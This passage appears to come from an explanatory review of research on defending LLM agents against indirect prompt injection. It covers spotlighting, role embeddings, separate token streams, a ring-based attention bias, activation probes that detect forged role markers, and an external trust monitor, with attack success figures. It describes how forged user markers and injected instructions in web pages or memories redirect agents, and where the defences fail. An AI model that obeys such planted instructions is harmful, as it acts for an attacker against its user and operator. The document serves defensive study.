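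Another gap is in identifying which memory supplied a value. Some of Louck's experiments did this by matching text, which an attacker could evade by disguising the value. A model might also assemble a value from several fragments in its reasoning. The guarantee covers only consequential actions, so an untrusted memory can still bias an answer.

Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026) go further in *PerMIT*, which hides outside content from the main agent until someone confirms its exact wording. They verified the core of their system in the proof checker Lean for runs of any length. They note that neither their proof nor Louck's shows that a deployed program follows its formal model.

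Across eight models, attacks on undefended agents succeeded 84% of the time when the outside content was stored directly and 68% when it was laundered. Louck's defence reduced both rates to 0%, which again follows from its rules when the labels are correct. It allowed every legitimate action that two trusted sources supported. Without this two-source approval, the success rate on legitimate tasks in a related test fell from 96% to 77%.

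An outside fact with fewer than two trusted sources always needed the user's approval. Louck doesn't know how often ordinary facts have two such sources. In Motwani's simulated office, only the user could vouch for an outside fact, so the assistant had to ask about every outside fact it relied on.

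## Marking origin in ways an attacker cannot write

The software around a model usually records which channel delivered each passage, but an ordinary model receives that information only through marks in the token stream. Several research groups have tried to pass this record to the model in a form that nobody can type. Others leave the model unchanged and use the record to check the model's conclusions or restrict what it can do.

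### Spotlighting and its later tests

An early method still relied on readable text. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) described three ways for an application to mark untrusted text before a model reads it. Delimiting puts symbols before and after the text. Datamarking replaces every space with an unusual character, so the mark runs through the whole passage. Encoding rewrites the text in a scheme such as base64, which capable models can decode as they read. In each case, the system prompt describes the mark and tells the model not to follow instructions in the marked text.

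Researchers at Microsoft tested these methods on 1,000 synthetic documents, each containing an instruction to reply with a single keyword. With no defence, the attack succeeded between 50% and 60% of the time when GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents. Delimiters cut that rate by about half, datamarking reduced it to 3.1%, and encoding reduced it to zero. Encoding also made GPT-3.5 Turbo much worse at ordinary tasks, though GPT-4 still performed them well.

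Hines and colleagues advised against delimiters because an attacker who learned the system prompt could copy them. For datamarking, they suggested a new random mark for each request. If the application draws *k* characters from a set of *N*, an attacker has a 1 in *N*ᵏ chance of guessing the mark. For five characters from a set of 20, that is 1 in 3.2 million. Such a mark is very hard to forge even though it is in-band, but a model can still ignore it. The 2024 attacks were all variations on the keyword instruction, so none of them imitated the marks.

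Attacks adapted to spotlighting succeeded far more often than fixed ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested spotlighting on AgentDojo, where the benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as rarely as 1% of the time. An automated search that adjusted its attacks to the defence succeeded more than 95% of the time, and people in a red-teaming competition found another 265 successful attacks. Nasr and colleagues say the version they tested used delimiters, so these figures don't measure randomised datamarking.

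Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, tested an interleaved version. They spread control tokens throughout the retrieved text and told Gemini 2.0 not to trust instructions between them. This also did poorly, with only marginal success even against attacks they had developed on a model with no defence.

Nasr and colleagues found no measurable difference between the types of attack that worked with prompt-based defences and without them. This suggests that the attackers didn't need to forge the mark, since a model can recognise that a passage is untrusted and still follow the instructions in it.

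Hines and colleagues compared the problem to early telephone networks, which sent control tones over the same line as the caller's voice. Separate frequencies prevented accidental interference, but people could still imitate the tones to make free calls. Telephone companies later moved the control signals to a separate channel. Hines and colleagues saw no straightforward way to do the same with the language models of 2024.

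### Role embeddings, position gaps and separate streams

Special tokens can partly solve the problem if typed text can never produce them. Yang and colleagues propose a tokenizer defence that keeps forged markers from getting the identifiers reserved for real ones. On some models, this stopped forged turns that a warning in the system message had failed to stop. It can't prevent a model from treating a look-alike made of ordinary tokens as a real marker. Zhan and colleagues mention a more radical proposal to use incompatible sets of tokens for instructions and data.

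Other designs mark every token instead of only the start of a message. A model first converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. Normally, a word gets the same embedding whether the user or a web page supplied it. With role embeddings, the software also gives the model each token's role, and the model adds a second list of numbers that depends only on that role. Every token of a forged user marker in a tool result would then carry the tool's role embedding, regardless of the marker's text.

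Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that a secure design needs an origin tag that users can't write and that every layer of the model preserves. They reject ordinary special tokens because an attacker can include them in untrusted input, though this works only where the software doesn't split typed markers into ordinary tokens. Their example of a better design is ASIDE, which transforms the embeddings so that instructions and data have different representations from the first layer. An attacker can't create that difference by typing text, but the model still has to learn how to use it.

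Position numbers can also mark origin. A model normally numbers the tokens in its input consecutively. Wang and colleagues, who had found that models followed position instead of role, proposed leaving gaps in the numbering between messages. If one message ended at position 50, for example, the next might start at 550. The software assigns these numbers, so a marker typed inside a message can't create a gap.

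Su, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stream LLMs*, go further and give each role its own stream of tokens. The streams run side by side like the columns of a table, and at each step the model can read one token from every input stream and write one to every output stream. Each stream has its own position counter and its own learned embedding:

*x*(*h*, *t*) = Embed(*y*) + *e*ₕ

Here *y* is the token at step *t* of stream *h*, and *e*ₕ is the embedding shared by everything in that stream. The format needs no typed boundaries between roles. But each token can draw on the earlier steps of every stream, so an instruction in one stream can still influence a reply in another.

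Su and colleagues trained two small models with separate streams and compared them with versions trained on the same data in a single stream. On one set of indirect injections, separate streams reduced the attack success rate from 76% to 42% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 81% to 42% for Qwen3-4B. On Gandalf, a test in which an attacker can repeatedly try to extract a secret, the rate stayed at about 96% for both models. Neither model was trained against attacks, so the improvement came from the separate streams alone.

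The security experiment had one stream each for the system message, the user's input and the assistant's reply. The attacks arrived in the user stream and succeeded if the reply broke the system message's rules. The results therefore show that streams can help a model separate its operator from everyone else, but not whether a model would distinguish its user from a web page, the distinction a forged user marker exploits.

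Edelman and colleagues object that the studies proposing role embeddings, position gaps and separate streams report better resistance to injections but never tested forged special tokens. The omission matters because a model can ignore a reliable mark, just as it can ignore special tokens, if its training data contain no forgeries. A model may learn more easily from a mark on every token than from one at the start of a message, but only a test with forged markers can show whether the model relies on the mark on each token.

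### Limiting what the model can read

The marks described so far give the model a cue that it may ignore. *Origin Is All You Need* (Zhang, Huang and Gu, 2026) also uses the mark to limit how much the model can read from untrusted text. Its provenance-aware transformer takes a label, called a ring, for each token. Ring 0 is the system prompt, ring 1 the assistant's own words, ring 2 the user's input and other permitted content, and ring 3 untrusted outside text. The application assigns each passage's ring according to the channel it came through, regardless of its content.

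The model adds an origin embedding for each token's ring to the token's usual embedding. Zhang and colleagues worried that this signal would fade, because the model rescales its internal values and ordinary embeddings can grow during training, so they let the model learn how strongly to weight the origin embedding. They also added an origin attention bias, which works in every layer.

The bias adds a number to the attention score for each pair of tokens, depending on their two rings:

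*a*ᵢⱼ = (*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ) / √*d* + *B*(*r*ᵢ, *r*ⱼ)

The first term is the usual score, which depends on the content of tokens *i* and *j*. The second comes from a table of 16 values, one for each pair of rings. Before the training against injections, the values for assistant or user tokens attending to ring 3 are set to a large negative number, −*δ*, and the rest are set to zero. This multiplies the weight of an untrusted token, relative to the others, by *e*^(−*δ*). If *δ* were 10, that relative weight would be about 22,000 times smaller.

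Zhang and colleagues trained each of four existing models in two stages, first on about 105,000 ordinary examples with ring labels, then on about 60,000 examples, 40% of which contained an injection. The table gives attack success rates for Llama-3-8B. The SEP test resembles the training data, while the other two use unfamiliar tasks and attacks.

| Version of Llama-3-8B | SEP | DataSentinel | Math-Tutor |
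| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 32.5% | 24.1% | 17.2% |
| Trained against injections, no origin components | 0.8% | 8.6% | 0.3% |
| Provenance-aware | 0.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Provenance-aware, attention bias switched off | 72.0% | 89.7% | 67.6% |

Ordinary training against injections accounts for most of the improvement on these three tests. The origin components help more against unfamiliar attacks, and their largest advantage was on a fourth test with Mistral-7B, where they reduced the attack success rate from 17.8% to almost zero. With these components, two attacks that used full knowledge of the Llama model's weights each succeeded less than 2% of the time.

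Switching off the bias made the model easier to attack than the original, even though the origin embeddings were still in place. The model had evidently not learned to resist ring 3 text using the embeddings alone. Embeddings may still be useful, because the model was trained with the bias, which left little need for another defence. A fairer test would train a model with embeddings and no bias.

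The results may be less useful than they look because of how the researchers labelled their data. In the second stage of training, they put an injected sentence inside a legitimate document and labelled only that sentence as ring 3. The rest of the document was ring 2, so the model could read it normally. A real application receives a web page whole, with nothing marking which sentence is the attack. It would have to put the entire page in ring 3, where the bias suppresses true and useful content along with the injection.

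Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the design suppresses legitimate ring 3 content and suggest dividing outside sources into more rings. Their test of ordinary usefulness doesn't measure how much this suppression reduces usefulness, because it used general requests instead of tasks that depend on outside documents. On the general requests, a judge preferred the adapted models' answers to the originals' between 43% and 61% of the time. If the club's web page from the earlier example were in ring 3, the agent might be safe from any instruction on the page but unable to find out when the meeting was.

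The paper reports no separate test with forged role markers. The design should handle them well, since a fake user message on a web page would be in ring 3 like the rest of the page, and the bias doesn't depend on what the tokens look like. The design would not help if the application assigned the wrong ring.

### Comparing the true role with the one the model assigns

Edelman and colleagues turned Ye and colleagues' role probes, which read a model's activations, into a detector. The harness already records which messages are tool results. The detector raises a flag if the probe indicates that the model takes part of a tool result for something else, such as a user message. The mark of origin is the harness's record, which never enters the model, so the method doesn't depend on the model heeding it.

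The probe is a linear classifier that estimates whether each token belongs to a tool result. It multiplies activations from every layer by learned weights and adds up the results. Edelman and colleagues trained it on artificial conversations, about 87,000 for each training run, with correct special tokens and messages made of random tokens. None of the conversations contained an injection or a meaningful sentence.

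Edelman and colleagues had not expected random text to work best. It may do so because random wording gives no hint of who is speaking, so the probe can't learn to recognise the typical style of a tool result and has to use the model's own representation of the role. They also trained probes on real web text, as Ye and colleagues had done, in more than 100 configurations for each of two models. Even the best of these performed worse than the probes trained with their own method.

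The tests used Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B. A tool result's score was the highest score of any token in it, so an attacker couldn't hide an injection by surrounding it with harmless text. The clean examples came from about 2,150 runs and conversations. The attacks included forged special tokens, imitations of a user's wording with no markers, and several kinds in between. Edelman and colleagues counted only attacks that made the model carry out the attacker's task at least once in eight runs, because a detector doesn't need to catch an attack that the model resists anyway.

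The comparison used detector settings that wrongly flagged between 0% and 1% of clean examples. For both models, the new probes caught more than 99% of the attacks with no false alarms. The probes also did better than classifiers trained on injections similar to those in the test.

There were no false alarms in about 2,150 examples, but the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 700, which might be a nuisance for an agent that reads thousands of tool results a day. The researchers also measured this on the same examples they used to set the threshold. In a separate check, they fixed a threshold in advance, applied it to 1,000 other clean conversations per model, and again found no false alarms.

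Of the defences that use the model's internal workings, this is the only one whose published tests focus on forged markers. Its main limit is that it detects only forged markers. If a model correctly identifies a web page as tool output and obeys it anyway, the probe's reading matches the recorded role, and the defence doesn't flag the attack. Many of the attacks that defeated spotlighting may have been of this kind. The study also doesn't test an attacker who optimises text against the probe.

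Running a probe requires access to a model's activations, so customers of a hosted model depend on its vendor to do it. Edelman and colleagues note that Anthropic already uses linear probes to flag injected instructions for Claude Opus 5, though those probes detect the instructions themselves rather than a mismatch between roles.

### A monitor outside the model

*Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, 2026) leaves the model unchanged and keeps the origin labels in a separate program, the monitor. Each input gets a ring based on the channel it came through. From most to least trusted, the rings are the system's instruction, the user's request, retrieved documents and web content. The monitor takes the task from the highest ring present and allows an outside action only if the inputs that control it meet a fixed trust level. As in the memory systems described earlier, anything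 derived from several inputs gets the lowest of their rings, and only a separate approval can raise it.

Shkolnikov proved that untrusted input can't change the task the monitor selects or authorise an action. A program checked all 8,729 possible configurations of a small version of the system and found no exception. A mathematical argument extends the result to inputs that have passed through any number of steps. The proof doesn't depend on the model, so an attacker who fully controls the model's output still can't authorise an action. It assumes that the software labels every channel correctly and that nobody has tampered with the monitor.

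The proof doesn't cover what the model writes. In one test, the system's task was to summarise the relationship between two characters, but it followed an injected instruction to answer with a haiku. The proof still held because the monitor had selected the right task and no unauthorised action followed.

Two further steps make such failures less common. The first, which Shkolnikov calls passivation, has the same model rewrite each less trusted input to remove commands and keep the facts. A wrapper then puts each input in a block labelled with its ring and a random string that changes with every request. Outsiders can't guess the string, but this is a form of spotlighting, and as with other forms, the model may disregard the label.

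On new test material, these steps raised the share of injections the system resisted from 27% to 94% with Gemma 4 26B. The number of clean tasks completed correctly fell from 23 to 22 out of 30. In an earlier test with only 12 cases per condition, the wrapper alone let through a quarter of the injections with three channels, while passivation alone stopped them all. The rewriting may therefore contribute more than the origin labels.

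Shkolnikov then had a different model write attacks against the finished system. The system resisted 87% of them, both when the attacker knew how the defence worked and when it saw only the system's answers. Each of the two tests used 30 scenarios, so the true rate could be from 70% to 95%. The attacker had a small search budget, so a more persistent one might succeed more often. The test attacks included a template that imitates a system message, but the paper gives no separate result for forged chat markers.

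The full system also named its sources more often than the undefended model. In 25 cases, a web page contained a relevant fact that the retrieved document lacked, and the answer was supposed to attribute that fact to the web. The full system did so in 92% of cases and the undefended model in none. The undefended model received all its inputs in one prompt without source labels, so it couldn't have known which facts came from the web. The result shows that a model can report a source when the software supplies it and instructs the model to report it, but not that models are bad at attribution when their inputs are unlabelled.

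The model writes these attribution labels. The monitor records that a web page was among the inputs, but it doesn't check whether the model attributed the right fact to that page.

### Sentences with more than one source

Origin marks describe a model's input text, but a model often combines several inputs in one sentence of output. Suppose the agent reads the club's page and the user's calendar, then writes, "The meeting has moved to Tuesday, when you have a dentist's appointment." The new day came from the web page and the appointment from the calendar.

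In the provenance-aware transformer, this whole sentence would be in ring 1 because the assistant wrote it. The model could then read all of it without restriction in later turns, including the part that came from the web. Separate streams would likewise give every word the assistant's embedding. A role probe would not flag the sentence, since the assistant did write it.

Shkolnikov's monitor would give the answer the ring of its least trusted input, the web page. This prevents the answer from authorising anything a web page couldn't, but it also treats the appointment as web content. The label shows that the web page was an input, but not which words it affected.

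Shkolnikov cites recent work that replaces fixed labels with a measure of how much each span of text influences the model's output, based on how the output changes when the input changes. Guo's deletion test for citations is similar, and its result depended on whether it measured influence on the whole answer or only on the false claim. The sentence about the dentist raises the same difficulty. The agent would have given the old day without the web page, would not have mentioned the appointment without the calendar, and might have written nothing without the user's question.
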